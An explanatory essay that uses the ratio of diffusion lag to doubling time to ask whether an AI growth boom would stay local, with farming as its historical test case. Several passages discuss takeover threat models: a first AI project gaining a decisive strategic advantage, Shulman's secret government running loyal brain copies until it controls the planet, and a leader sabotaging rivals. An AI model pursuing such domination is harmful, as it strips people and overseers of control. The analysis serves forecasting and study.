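# Would an AI growth boom stay where it starts? Comparing how fast technology spreads with how fast the leading economy doubles

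## What would it mean for a new way of growing to stay in one place?

For centuries most of the world's economies grew slowly and at similar rates. That changed with the Industrial Revolution, when Britain began to grow faster, followed by other countries in Western Europe and North America. Their incomes pulled away from everyone else's, in what historians call the Great Divergence. The new technology eventually reached other places, but it took a very long time. In 1800 income per person in Mali was about a fifth of Britain's, and today it is about a twenty-fifth, according to *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), an analysis by the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving.

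Artificial intelligence may set off another acceleration in economic growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), the White House asked whether to expect a second Great Divergence if it does. The answer depends on how fast the leading economy grows and how soon other economies adopt its methods. Even a very fast-growing economy gains little on the rest if its methods spread at once, while a modest growth advantage is enough to put it far ahead if nobody copies it for two hundred years.

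### Growth modes

A growth mode is a long period in which the economy grows at a roughly steady rate. The idea comes from Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, whose *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998) described two million years of economic history as a short series of such periods. The figures below come from his May 2000 revision.

Nobody measured world output before the last century or two. The economic historian Brad De Long estimated earlier output from population, assuming that consumption per person stayed roughly constant for most of history. Hanson replaced the oldest population figures in De Long's series with newer estimates that drew on genetic evidence, which gave him 54 data points. He fitted a curve that combines several exponential processes, each with its own fixed doubling time. In the version he preferred, an extra parameter for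 each transition sets how abruptly the faster process takes over from the slower one. A curve with three processes fitted the series with an average error of 1.7%.

| Growth mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant | Speed relative to the mode before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | about 2,000,000 BC | – |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 (projected) | about 140 times |

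The world economy has never doubled in 6.3 years, the figure for industry. When Hanson wrote, it was doubling about every 15 years. He attributed the difference to a slow changeover, in which the industrial process would outweigh the older one only from 2020. The faster rate has not appeared. World output took about 19 years to double from its level in 2000. Hanson also tried a plain sum of four exponentials, which gives 15 years for industry directly but adds a mode with a 58-year doubling time that he found hard to interpret. Fifteen years is the safer number, and Hanson used it in *Economics Of The Singularity*, his 2008 article for general readers in IEEE Spectrum.

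To estimate how fast the economy would double in a fourth mode that resembled the earlier ones, Hanson divided 6.3 years by the speed-ups he had found, including one for the much earlier growth of animal brains. He got doubling times of 1.3, 2.1 and 2.3 weeks. In the abstract of a later version, he wrote of a doubling time "measured in days, not years". These numbers look more precise than they are. The same exercise with the sum of four exponentials gives anything from under three weeks to four years. In IEEE Spectrum, Hanson wrote that growth would speed up by 60 to 250 times and that the economy would then double in a week to a month. Starting from a 15-year doubling time, those factors give three weeks to three months, so the week-to-month range fits the 6.3-year figure better. In a more recent and looser forecast, which *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* quotes, Hanson wrote that after a transition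 of roughly a decade, the economy may double "every few months or faster".

The dates are even less reliable. When Hanson refitted his preferred curve using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry barely changed, but the projected date of its dominance moved from 2020 to 2060. The underlying data are also poor, and a participant in the forum discussion *does economic history point toward a singularity* doubted that applying elaborate mathematics to them adds much to verbal argument. The same history can also be read as one continuous acceleration with no steady periods. Hanson tested a simple curve of that kind and found that it fit much worse, with an average error of 10% and infinite output in 2004.

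The series is useful for judging whether a boom stays local mainly because it lists earlier cases. Farming and industry each began somewhere, and we can ask how much the people there gained. The series alone does not show this, because it describes the whole world. When a new mode is young, the leading place may already be growing at roughly the new rate while world growth has hardly changed.

### Doubling time, diffusion lag and lag ratio

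The doubling time is the time an economy takes to double its output at its current growth rate. At 7% a year it is about ten years, and at 18% a little over four.

The diffusion lag is the time between a technology's use in the leading place and its comparable use elsewhere, not just its first use there. The Coefficient Giving analysis gives the example of a friend in Benin who uses ChatGPT all the time, but automating an economy also takes machines, reliable electricity, cheap credit and managers who can reorganise a firm, all of which poor countries have less of. Low wages also make replacing workers with robots less worthwhile. A country can therefore have the tool for years before using it to produce on the leader's scale.

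The lag ratio is the diffusion lag divided by the leading economy's doubling time. Suppose the leader doubles every 10 years and others copy it after 20. The lag ratio is 2, so the leader doubles twice before others copy it. It gains fourfold on a follower that stood still in the meantime, and somewhat less on one that kept growing at its old, slower rate. With the same 20-year lag and a doubling time of 40 years, the ratio is one half and the gain is at most about 40%.

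Coefficient Giving models a more realistic case, in which poor countries automate along the same path as rich ones but ten years later, and growth at the frontier rises to about 18% a year. At that rate, an economy doubles about 2.4 times in ten years, reaching a little over five times its original size. In the full model, which also tracks the gradual build-up of automation, average income in the developing world ends up at about a fifth of what it would have been with no lag.

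### The basement AI of 2008

The question first came up in a more extreme form. In June 2008, some people who thought about advanced AI worried that a single program, "an AI in some basement", might grow powerful enough within a few weeks to take over the world. Hanson replied in *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) with what psychologists call an outside view, a forecast based on similar past cases, here the starts of earlier growth modes, instead of the details of the case at hand. The day before, in *History of Transition Inequality* (2008), he had argued that first movers gained less with each successive transition, and he expected only moderate inequality from the next one. He also considered in passing the possibility that a first mover's head start lasts "some fixed ratio of a doubling time", which is the lag ratio.

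That autumn he debated the matter at length with Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Yudkowsky expected "a fast, local increase in capability" (quoted in *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*), with "fast" meaning weeks or hours. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange. Hanson put the chance at under 1% that a single hand-coded AI would suddenly go from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful, and thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%.

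Much of the quarrel was about which past events count as similar. Yudkowsky thought farming and industry were a poor guide to a machine that redesigns itself, and would compare it only with the origin of life. Hanson later answered in *Foom Debate, Again* that the transitions to humans, farming and industry are a weak but useful guide, which seems fair given that there are only three of them.

Hanson also described the AI scenario he found most plausible, in which companies race to build software copies of human brains. He could not see how the leading project could be much more than a year ahead, and thought a leading nation might at most dominate the world as Britain once did. Carl Shulman, who contributed to the debate, disagreed. He imagined a government that secretly builds the first copies, using scans of loyal people only, and has the copies work at thousands of times human speed until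 it controls the planet. He noted that this would go far beyond anything Britain achieved.

Shulman's worry could be right even on Hanson's own numbers. Hanson's figure for the lead is a year, but he also expected the next economy to double in a week to a month. Even at the slow end of that range, the economy would double twelve times in a year, growing by a factor of about 4,000. The leader might not grow that much during its lead, because Hanson's year is a lead in building the first brain copy, before growth has reached its new speed. Still, whether a clock-time lead, meaning one measured in months or years, is short or long depends on how fast the leader is growing.

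Rapid progress in AI has since brought the question back in a less extreme form. 80,000 Hours, in *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, reports that few people now find an overnight takeoff plausible, but that AI systems that speed up AI research could bring very large changes within months. People now more often discuss a country outgrowing everyone else than a project in a basement doing so.

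### A firm, a country or a bloc

"Local" can refer to one firm, one country or a group of countries that trade and share technology. The same boom can be local at one scale and not at another. Hanson pointed out that Britain started the Industrial Revolution but gained little relative to the rest of Western Europe, while Western Europe gained considerably relative to outsiders.

The choice of unit changes both the diffusion lag and the number of doublings the leader needs to reach half of world output. The lag changes because neighbours and trading partners may copy each other long before distant countries do. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives figures for a rough comparison. The United States produces about a quarter of world output. To reach half, it would have to triple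 its output while other countries' output stayed constant, which takes about 1.6 doublings. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half, so they need none.

A single company, by contrast, would start far behind the rest of the world. Forethought generously assumes it has $1 trillion of machines and buildings, against about $400 trillion elsewhere, so it would need almost nine doublings to draw level. If its rivals caught up after about nine months, its physical capital would have to double every month. Forethought initially thought growth that fast was unlikely immediately after AI reaches human level, and estimated a doubling time of around a year. In a later note in the essay, it calls the company scenario more plausible than that estimate suggests, because the relevant AI would by then be well beyond human level.

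### Temporary and permanent leads

Once followers adopt the new mode of growth, the leader no longer pulls further ahead merely because it started earlier, but this alone doesn't restore the old shares of world output. Coefficient Giving sketches several ways its fivefold gap could develop. If growth settles at the same high rate everywhere, the gap stays at about five to one indefinitely. If the AI boost wears off, the gap closes, because followers are still getting their boost after the leader has slowed down. It also closes if poorer countries grow faster than the frontier for a while, as standard growth theory predicts for places short of capital. If the frontier growth rate keeps rising without limit, the gap also grows without limit, because the same ten-year lag contains more and more doublings.

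Forethought also describes how a temporary lead could become permanent. Growth must slow when an economy nears the limits of what technology can do, and latecomers then catch up. But a leader that had already taken most of the solar system's energy and materials would keep its advantage, because others can't copy resources the way they copy technology. Forethought's larger concern is that such a lead could amount to a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for an advantage big enough to let its holder dominate the world.

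A boom stays fully local only if the place where it starts, or a bloc around it, gains a much larger share of world output and keeps it. The lag ratio helps determine the size of the gain, but whether the gain lasts is a separate question. Even a temporary gain can last a long time. Mali still hasn't caught up, more than two centuries after the Industrial Revolution began.

### The test and its inputs

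To test whether a new way of growing stays in one place, we can divide the time other economies take to reach comparable use of the new technology by the time the leading economy takes to double. The larger the result, the more the leading economy gains before the others begin to grow as it does.

To apply it, one needs to know:

- who the leader and the followers are, and what share of output the leader starts with;
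- the leader's own doubling time in the new mode, which may be much shorter than the world's;
- the diffusion lag, counted up to comparable use and not to first use;
- how fast the followers grow while they wait.

Technology may also spread faster when the economy grows faster, in which case the ratio of the lag to the doubling time could stay about the same even in an economy that doubles every month. If the lag instead stays at ten years while the doubling time falls to one month, the ratio is 120.

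## Why compare the lag with the doubling time?

A given lag sets followers back more when the leading economy grows faster, and dividing the lag by the doubling time accounts for this. When growth is steady, this lag ratio also shows how far behind the follower ends up, although the size of the gap depends on how the technology spreads. In the simplest case, the follower repeats the leader's history some years later. More realistically, it copies some things immediately and others much later.

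### A pure delay

Suppose the leader's output per person doubles every T years, and the follower reaches each level L years after the leader did. Today the follower is where the leader was L years ago. Since then the leader has doubled L/T times, so it is ahead by a factor of

2^(L/T)

The lag ratio, which is the lag divided by the doubling time, is the number of times the leader doubles during the lag. With a lag of 30 years and a doubling time of 10 years, the leader doubles three times and becomes eight times as rich. A lag of 30 weeks and a doubling time of 10 weeks give the same factor of eight.

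The lag ratio sets how many times larger the leader is, and that factor stays the same over time because the formula contains no date. Ten years later, both economies have doubled once more and the leader is still eight times as large. Forethought makes the same point about present-day economies: if the United States produces eight times as much as Britain and both grow at the same exponential rate, the factor stays at eight. In *Asymmetric Growth and Institutions in an Interdependent World*, Acemoglu, Robinson and Verdier (2017) reached a similar result with a model where countries choose how strongly to encourage innovation and can build on each other's inventions. In the long run they all grow at the same rate, but the countries that leave most of the inventing to others stay poorer.

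The gap widens while the leader is still speeding up. Coefficient Giving compares this to two cyclists riding thirty seconds apart. The distance between them stays the same on the flat but grows when the first rider reaches a downhill stretch. *Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026), the technical note behind that analysis, derives the fivefold gap in the scenario with a ten-year delay. At any moment, the logarithm of the gap equals the extra growth that an economy with no delay has already had and the delayed one has not. The AI boost builds up over 15 years to 16 percentage points of growth a year. The gap therefore widens until year 25, when the delayed economy also has the full boost, and then stays at e^(0.16 × 10), or 4.95.

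The follower keeps growing at its old rate during the lag, so only the leader's extra growth widens the gap. If the old doubling time is T₀, the follower doubles L/T₀ times during the lag, and the leader gains on it by a factor of 2^(L/T − L/T₀). Subtracting L/T₀ matters little when the new mode is much faster than the old. In Hanson's farming era, with its doubling time of 909 years, a follower grew by about 8% in a century. In Latham-Proença's scenario, where growth rises from 2% to 18% a year, the subtraction reduces the exponent by a ninth.

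Applying the formula to real countries requires a lag between levels of use. Comin and Mestieri (2014), in *Technology Diffusion*, describe the usage lag of a technology, which is the number of years since the United States last had the level of use that another country has now. Uruguay in 1990 produced as much electricity per person as the United States had in 1949, a usage lag of 41 years. Spain in 2002 had as many personal computers per person as the United States in 1989, a lag of 13 years. The size of the gap also depends on how fast American use grew during the lag. A 41-year lag means a fourfold gap if American use doubled about every 20 years, and an almost 300-fold gap if it doubled every five.

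### Gradual catch-up

Followers rarely repeat the leader's history in order. *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth* (Nelson and Phelps, 1966) offers two models of how technology spreads. In the first, the technology in use lags behind the best available, and the lag shortens as managers become better educated. Nelson and Phelps found this model unsatisfactory, partly because the lag stays the same however profitable the unused techniques are. In the second, the technology in use improves each year by a fraction of its distance from the best available, and education raises that fraction. Nelson and Phelps were thinking of the gap between the techniques that exist and the ones firms use, but the same equations can describe a follower that copies a leader and invents nothing itself.

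Call the leader's level A, the follower's level B, the leader's growth rate g, and the fraction of the gap that the follower closes each year c. The follower gains c × (A − B) a year, so it grows at a rate of c × (A − B)/B. If it is far behind, it has a lot to copy and grows faster than the leader. As it gets closer, less remains to copy and its growth slows. If it starts very close, it grows more slowly than the leader and drops back. Either way, the two end up growing at the same rate. At that point c × (A − B)/B equals g, which rearranges to

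A/B = 1 + g/c

Suppose the follower closes 5% of the gap each year. If the leader grows at 2% a year, the ratio of the leader's level to the follower's settles at 1.4. If the leader grows at 20%, the ratio settles at 5. A pure delay of 20 years gives nearly the same ratio at 2% growth, about 1.5, but a much larger one at 20%, about 55.

The average lag in the gradual model is 1/c, so the right delay to compare with 5% a year is 20 years. Some of the leader's technology reaches the follower almost at once, and some takes much longer than 20 years. Setting L equal to 1/c lets us express the gradual model in terms of the lag ratio, L/T, too. An economy that grows continuously at rate g has a doubling time, T, of about 0.69/g years, so the leader's level settles at 1 + 0.69 × L/T times the follower's.

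| Lag ratio | Leader's level relative to the follower's, pure delay | Leader's level relative to the follower's, gradual catch-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 5 | 32 | 4.5 |

The pure-delay and gradual catch-up models give almost the same gap between leader and follower at a lag ratio of 0.1, and similar gaps at 1. At 5, the gap is about seven times larger under a pure delay, because it rises exponentially with the ratio in that model and linearly under gradual catch-up. The difference comes from the technology that arrives early. At a ratio of 5, gradual catch-up brings the follower about 18% of what the leader develops within one doubling time, while a pure delay brings it nothing until five doublings have passed. Early arrivals matter a lot in a fast-growing economy because each doubling adds as much as all earlier growth.

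If the leader doubles every month and others are ten years behind, the lag ratio is 120. The pure-delay formula then gives a gap of 2^120, a 37-digit number that no physical economy could produce, while gradual catch-up gives about 84. So to estimate the gap in an AI boom that fast, we need to know the average lag, whether followers get some of the new technology early, and whether they would still close the same fraction of the gap each year.

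The choice of model also affects how to use lags from the past. If a follower closes 5% of the gap each year and the leader grows at 2%, a historian would record a usage lag of about 17 years, because the leader was at the follower's present level that long ago. Someone who assumed the same lag for a leader growing at 20% would expect the leader's level to be about 29 times the follower's. In the gradual model it is only 5 times the follower's, because the usage lag shrinks to about eight years even though the follower still closes 5% of the gap each year.

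### Followers that cannot keep pace

Both models assume that the follower eventually grows as fast as the leader. *Human Capital and Technology Diffusion* (Benhabib and Spiegel, 2005) tested this by extending the Nelson-Phelps model to allow for followers too far behind to absorb much of what the leader knows. In the extended version, called logistic diffusion, a country with too little human capital can grow more slowly than the leader and fall further behind. The paper's estimates, from a cross-section of countries between 1960 and 1995, favoured this version.

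In the simplest form of logistic diffusion, a follower that invents nothing itself grows at c × (1 − B/A), so it can never grow faster than c, however far behind it is. If c is 5% and the leader grows at 2%, the leader's level settles at about 1.7 times the follower's. If the leader grows at 20%, the follower falls further behind every year. A country can therefore keep pace in one growth mode and fall steadily behind in the next without becoming any worse at copying. But the evidence comes from decades in which the leading economy grew slowly, so it is a weak guide to how much a follower could absorb if the leader were growing ten times as fast.

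Rasmus Andersen, who wrote the *AGI Growth Atlas*, raised a related objection to Coefficient Giving's fixed ten-year lag. He argued that many countries never finished adopting earlier technologies, such as electricity, and that AI might automate the low-wage work that poor countries once used to enter export markets, closing off the usual way of catching up. Coefficient Giving accepted that its assumption is probably too optimistic.

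Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, describes the same danger with a different cycling image. A rider close behind the leader is sheltered from the wind but loses that shelter by falling too far back. Similarly, a follower just behind the frontier can copy easily, while one far behind may lack the knowledge or equipment to use what the leader has developed. A sufficiently advanced leader might also become better at stopping leaks or sabotaging its rivals.

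### From a gap to a share of world output

Whether the boom stays local depends on the leader's starting share of world output as well as how far ahead it gets. A small country could become eight times as rich as its neighbours and still produce very little of the world's output.

Say the leader begins with a share s of world output and the rest of the world stands still. After n doublings its output is s × 2^n, against 1 − s elsewhere. It passes half of world output when the two are equal, which happens after

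n = log2((1 − s)/s)

doublings. From 25%, as for the United States, it takes 1.6 doublings, from 10% it takes 3.2, and from 1% it takes 6.6.

At a lag ratio of one, the leader doubles once before others follow. This takes it from 25% of world output to 40%, or from 1% to just under 2%, so a ratio of one has no special significance for world shares. For the leader to pass half of world output under a pure delay, the ratio has to exceed the number of doublings given by the formula. With gradual catch-up, it has to be higher still. The table compares the two cases, assuming that output rises in proportion to technology and that the gap was negligible at the start.

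| Leader's starting share | Lag ratio needed to reach half, pure delay | Lag ratio needed to reach half, gradual catch-up | Share at a lag ratio of 5, pure delay | Share at a lag ratio of 5, gradual catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.6 | 2.9 | 91% | 60% |
| 10% | 3.2 | 11.5 | 78% | 33% |
| 1% | 6.6 | 141 | 24% | 4% |

If the lag is five times the doubling time, a leader that starts with a quarter of world output gets past half in both models. Whether a leader that starts with a tenth gets past half depends on how the technology spreads. A leader that starts with 1% stays below half in both models, and with gradual catch-up it would need an implausibly high ratio of lag to doubling time to pass half.

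The rest of the world grows too. If it doubles every Tr years, the leader has to double n/(1 − T/Tr) times to reach half of the world economy. Suppose the leader starts at 25% and doubles every 10 years while everyone else doubles every 20. It then needs 3.2 doublings, which take 32 years, twice as long as if the others had not grown. If it doubles every year instead, it needs 1.7 doublings, compared with 1.6 if the others had not grown. The correction is therefore large for a modest acceleration and small for an extreme one, unless the boom also speeds up growth elsewhere, for instance through trade.

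Followers also do not all adopt the technology at the same time. If the leader starts with 25% of world output, and close allies producing another 35% adopt the technology immediately, the leader and its allies grow together. The leader's share can then never rise above 25/60, or about 42%, however long the remaining countries wait.

### Bostrom's comparison with the length of takeoff

Bostrom also compares a lead with the speed of growth, but for rival AI projects instead of the economies that the lag ratio covers. He uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from human-level AI to AI far beyond human ability, and asks whether the first project to complete it would gain a decisive strategic advantage and so be able to dominate the world.

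He starts with the ratio of the time separating two projects to the length of the takeoff. If takeoff lasts hours, days or weeks, the first project will almost certainly finish before the second begins. If it lasts many years or decades, several projects are likely to be taking off at the same time. In between, either could happen. A ratio of one is a natural dividing line, because two takeoffs overlap only if the gap between them is shorter than the takeoff itself.

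Projects whose takeoffs overlap can still finish far apart. In Bostrom's example, takeoff lasts a year, and the leading project starts it six months before its nearest rival. The system takes nine months to reach the "crossover", after which it contributes more to its own improvement than its developers and everyone else do. It then takes three more months to reach strong superintelligence. The leader therefore finishes in month 12, while the rival reaches the crossover only in month 15. The six-month lead is half the length of the whole takeoff but twice the length of its final, fastest phase.

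For this reason, the doubling time is usually a better measure than the length of the whole transition. In one of Bostrom's illustrative models, a system's capability grows a thousandfold in about 18 months after the crossover. That is ten doublings, averaging less than two months each. A two-month lead is short compared with 18 months, but it typically spans more than one doubling, and the later doublings are faster than the average.

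Bostrom looked at six technology races between the United States and the Soviet Union to estimate how large the gaps between projects might be. The table gives his dates and gaps, along with the next country to follow. The last row covers missiles that carry several warheads, each with its own target.

| Technology | United States | Soviet Union | Gap in months | Next country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
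| Fission bomb | 1945 | 1949 | 49 | Britain, 1952 |
| Fusion bomb | 1952 | 1953 | 36 | Britain, 1957 |
| Satellite launch | 1958 | 1957 | 4 | France, 1965 |
| Human spaceflight | 1961 | 1961 | 1 | China, 2003 |
| Intercontinental missile | 1959 | 1960 | 4 | Britain, 1968, with American missiles |
| Multiple-warhead missile | 1970 | 1975 | 60 | Britain, 1979 |

Bostrom concludes that gaps of a few months to a few years are typical, but he calls them "often somewhat arbitrary" because they depend on which achievements count as equivalent. For the fusion bomb, he lists the Soviet Union's 1953 test of a bomb with some fusion reactions, but counts the gap to 1955, when it tested its first "true" fusion bomb, which got most of its power from fusion. Counted to the 1953 test, the gap would be about nine months. For human spaceflight, he counts one month between Yuri Gagarin's orbit of the Earth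 in April 1961 and an American flight in May that did not reach orbit. The first American reached orbit ten months after Gagarin.

These races are a better guide to competition between superpowers than to the spread of a technology through the world economy. Both superpowers spent heavily to keep up, and spying and published information often helped the one behind. The third country typically followed five to nine years after the first, but in human spaceflight it took 42. The dates also mark a country's first success or deployment, whereas the diffusion lag runs until its use is comparable to the leader's.

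Bostrom suggests that mathematical inventions may be more like AI because they need no new physical infrastructure. Academics discovered two central ideas of modern cryptography in 1976 and 1978, but cryptographers at a British government agency had known them since the early 1970s. Here too the gap was a few years, even though nobody outside the agency knew there was anything to copy.

Even a lead of several years may not bring domination. The United States had the only atomic bombs for four years and did not use them to subdue the Soviet Union. In KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), an online reading group on Bostrom's book, one participant thought the United States could have done so by attacking Soviet cities. Another doubted it, because the Soviet Union had lost much of its army and industry in 1941 and 1942 and still recovered.

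The group also disagreed about how much of the world economy a project would need. One member started with an estimate that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times as productive, a little over 13 doublings, to outcompete the rest of the world. He thought this far too strict, since a project might need only enough power to overcome the world's main armies, or might steal what others produce. Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, replied that a thousandfold increase would still leave the team smaller than the world's militaries. He also thought AI looked better suited to production than to war, so a very productive firm was more likely to lose its assets by force than to seize everyone else's. Half of world output is a convenient threshold for calling a boom local, but it is neither necessary nor sufficient for domination.

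Gradual AI progress doesn't rule out Bostrom's scenario, because gradual growth can still be fast compared with the lag. Some people reject the scenario because they expect progress to be gradual. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* paraphrases their argument that, as in the Industrial Revolution, many projects will advance together, trade with and steal from each other, and band together against whoever is ahead. Sharing and stealing do shorten the lag, and coalitions can offset a lead, but the size of the lead also depends on how fast the economy doubles. In an economy that doubles every 15 years, a lag of 49 months, like the one for the fission bomb, puts the leader about 20% ahead. If the economy doubles every year, the same lag puts the leader ahead by a factor of 17 under a pure delay, or a little under four if the follower catches up gradually.

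## What was the ratio for farming?

Farming took about 3,000 years to spread from the Near East to north-west Europe, and the economy of the farming era doubled about every 900 years. This gives a lag ratio of 3.3. Under a pure delay, the region that farmed first would have pulled ahead by a factor of ten before the north-west began to farm. Archaeologists know the lag fairly well, but the doubling time could easily be wrong by a factor of two, which would make the gap threefold or a hundredfold instead.

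### The lag

Archaeologists measure the spread of farming with radiocarbon dates from the earliest farming sites in each region. *Tracing the Origin and Spread of Agriculture in Europe* (Pinhasi, Fort and Ammerman, 2005) compared the ages of 735 sites with their distances from the places where farming may have begun. The relationship was close to a straight line, which implies that farming spread at a fairly steady speed of 0.6 to 1.3 km a year. At that pace, it took more than 3,000 years, or about a hundred generations, to reach north-west Europe.

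Ancient DNA gives similar dates. *Population genomics of post-glacial western Eurasia* (Allentoft, Sikora and colleagues, 2024) analysed 317 newly sequenced ancient human genomes together with more than 1,300 published ones. Ancestry from the early farmers of Anatolia, in what is now Turkey, appeared in the Balkans about 8,700 years ago and in Denmark about 5,900 years ago.

The lag also depends on when we start counting. People in the Near East domesticated different plants and animals in different places over several thousand years. *Tendencies in the Tempo of Prehistoric Agricultural Expansions* (Fort, 2025) reports that farming reaches Europe about 2,000 years too early in simulations where it spreads from Jericho starting at the site's oldest Neolithic date, almost 12,000 years ago. The simulations give reasonable arrival times if the spread starts about 9,000 years ago, when Near Eastern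 farmers had the full set of crops and animals. Denmark was about 3,100 years behind counting from that later date and about 6,000 years behind counting from the oldest date at Jericho, but for most of the time between those two dates the Near East didn't yet have the kind of farming that Denmark later took up.

The 3,000-year lag is for the far end of the overland route, not the average follower. Some followers waited much less time and others longer. Farmers who travelled by sea along the western Mediterranean covered 3,200 km in about 400 years, less than half a doubling time. In the eastern Baltic, people began to keep domesticated animals or grow crops only about 4,800 years ago, a lag of 4,200 years and a ratio of 4.7.

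Rice spread across East Asia at a similar speed. Farmers in the Yangtze basin domesticated it independently of the Near East, and it then spread at 0.7 to 1.3 km a year, according to estimates Fort reviews. The most distant sites in the analysis are about 3,000 km away in a straight line, or 4,000 km by the shortest route on foot. Dividing each distance by the speeds estimated for it gives a lag of roughly 3,100 to 4,300 years. Fort finds that twelve large expansions of farming or herding on four continents typically moved at about 1 km a year, although several were at least twice as fast.

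### The doubling time

Hanson's preferred curve gives a doubling time of 909 years for the farming era, and his simpler sum of exponentials gives 860 years. His early output figures come from population estimates, so both doubling times really measure population growth.

Other population estimates give slower growth. *Global population*, an analysis of world population since 10,000 BC, finds growth of 0.0665% a year between about 4800 and 800 BC, which means a doubling every 1,040 years. It finds a rate a sixth as high between 10,000 and 4800 BC, when farming was still rare. *Agriculture, population growth, and statistical analysis of the radiocarbon record* uses radiocarbon dates to track population and finds growth of 0.04% a year for most of the past 12,000 years, or a doubling about every 1,730 years.

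The radiocarbon study also found that societies taking up farming grew no faster than foraging societies of the same period. If so, farmers did not become more numerous relative to foragers during the lag, however many times their own numbers doubled. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe*, however, compared radiocarbon dates with the ages of people buried in cemeteries, and both indicated strong population growth when farming arrived.

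Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, doubts that any of these data can settle the matter. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, he calls the data on premodern growth "mostly extremely unreliable". He found that the economist Michael Kremer's widely used 1993 population series takes its figures for 10,000 to 400 BC from a single speculative paragraph in a book written decades earlier. Garfinkel was mainly criticising the idea that growth sped up steadily as the world economy got larger. But his criticism also applies to Hanson's 909-year figure, because Hanson's series takes its population figures for the same millennia from Kremer's, by way of De Long.

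Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, agreed that much of the historical data is made up, often by people who already had a model of population growth in mind. He thought population might have doubled only about every 2,000 years before AD 1. He didn't trust the radiocarbon record either, because when people change how they live, they also change what they leave for archaeologists to date.

The table shows the effect on the ratio, with the lag fixed at 3,000 years. The last two columns give the leader's level relative to the follower's.

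| Doubling time | Basis | Lag ratio | Pure delay | Gradual catch-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 450 years | half of Hanson's estimate | 6.7 | about 100 | 5.6 |
| 900 years | Hanson's estimate, rounded | 3.3 | 10 | 3.3 |
| 1,040 years | world population, 4800 to 800 BC | 2.9 | 7 | 3.0 |
| 1,730 years | radiocarbon record | 1.7 | 3.3 | 2.2 |
| 1,800 years | twice Hanson's estimate | 1.7 | 3.2 | 2.2 |

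A reasonable central estimate of the ratio for farming is about 3, but it could have been anywhere from 1.7 to 6.7. Both alternative population estimates suggest it was lower than 3.3. Under a pure delay, halving the doubling time squares the gap, while doubling that time reduces the gap to its square root. With gradual catch-up, the gap ranges only from about two to six.

Farming populations could grow far faster than any of these rates for a short time. Pinhasi and colleagues use anthropological records that show initial growth of about 3% a year, which doubles a population in about 23 years. This figure is unsuitable for the ratio because the growth didn't last, and 3,000 years at that rate would mean 130 doublings. *Explaining population booms and busts in Mid-Holocene Europe* describes a common pattern in which a region's population rose quickly after the first farmers arrived and fell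 again within a few hundred years.

### More people, not richer people

Hanson notes that for most of history, new ways of producing more mainly led to larger populations that still lived close to subsistence. A tenfold lead for the first farmers would therefore not have made each of them ten times as rich. For farming, the pure-delay formula has to refer to total output, which rose and fell with population.

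Population could absorb the gains because it could grow much faster than farming improved. A doubling every 900 years is growth of less than 0.1% a year, against 3% for farmers on new land. At that rate, settlers in a valley that could feed ten times their number would fill it in under 80 years. *The Invisible Cliff* (Puleston, Tuljapurkar and Winterhalder, 2014) models this process for a farming society in a new habitat. In the model, the population grows steadily while there is surplus food. Then food shortages quickly raise deaths and reduce births, and the hardship lasts indefinitely.

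Farming also seems to have raised the number of births per woman. *Life History Transitions at the Origins of Agriculture* cites an estimate, from cemetery data, that it rose from 4.5 to 10 in the Levant. With so many more children to feed, a better harvest could raise living standards only briefly.

The gap should therefore show up in how densely people lived, and estimates of the difference between farmers and foragers are of roughly the right size:

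- *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* puts the population of farming sites at two to eight times that of foraging sites.
- Tsoupas, Reyna-Blanco and colleagues (2025), in *Local increases in admixture with hunter-gatherers followed the initial expansion*, estimate a factor of about five, with a likely range of three to seven. They fitted simulations of the spread from Anatolia into central Europe to the genomes of 67 ancient people. Their figure is for effective population size, which geneticists infer from genetic diversity and which can differ a lot from a head count.

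With a 900-year doubling time, gradual catch-up predicts one gap and a pure delay predicts another, and both ranges lie mostly between the two. This only weakly supports the lag ratio, because if farming simply lets a given area feed five times as many people, farmers will live five times as densely as foragers whether the lag is 300 years or 3,000.

### Who the later farmers were

We can't tell from the gap in numbers whether Europe's foragers took up farming or lost their land to farmers. In *History of Transition Inequality*, Hanson wrote that invading farmers made up about 20–50% of the population in Europe, Africa and Bali after the transition. The rest descended from locals, who he thought had copied the newcomers' techniques fast enough to survive.

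For much of Europe, this figure is far too low. Allentoft and colleagues found that farmers almost completely replaced hunter-gatherers in many areas west of a line from the Black Sea to the Baltic. Hunter-gatherer ancestry among the farmers there rarely exceeded 10%. Exceptions included early farmers in Portugal, with 27–43%, and farmers in Denmark, with up to about 25%, though most of the Danish share came from hunter-gatherers elsewhere in western Europe. East of the line, local people kept their hunter-gatherer ancestry and continued foraging until about 5,000 years ago.

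*Modeling the European Neolithic expansion suggests predominant within-group mating* (LaPolice, Williams and Huber, 2025) cites earlier work that puts farmer ancestry above 75% throughout Neolithic Europe. In the paper's own sample of 618 people, farmer ancestry fell by about eight percentage points per 1,000 km from the origin of farming. So a better figure for Europe west of the line is at least three quarters, and often more than nine tenths. That figure doesn't apply to Africa or Bali, where the evidence is different, although Fort concludes that migration was also the main way farming spread in most of the expansions he reviews.

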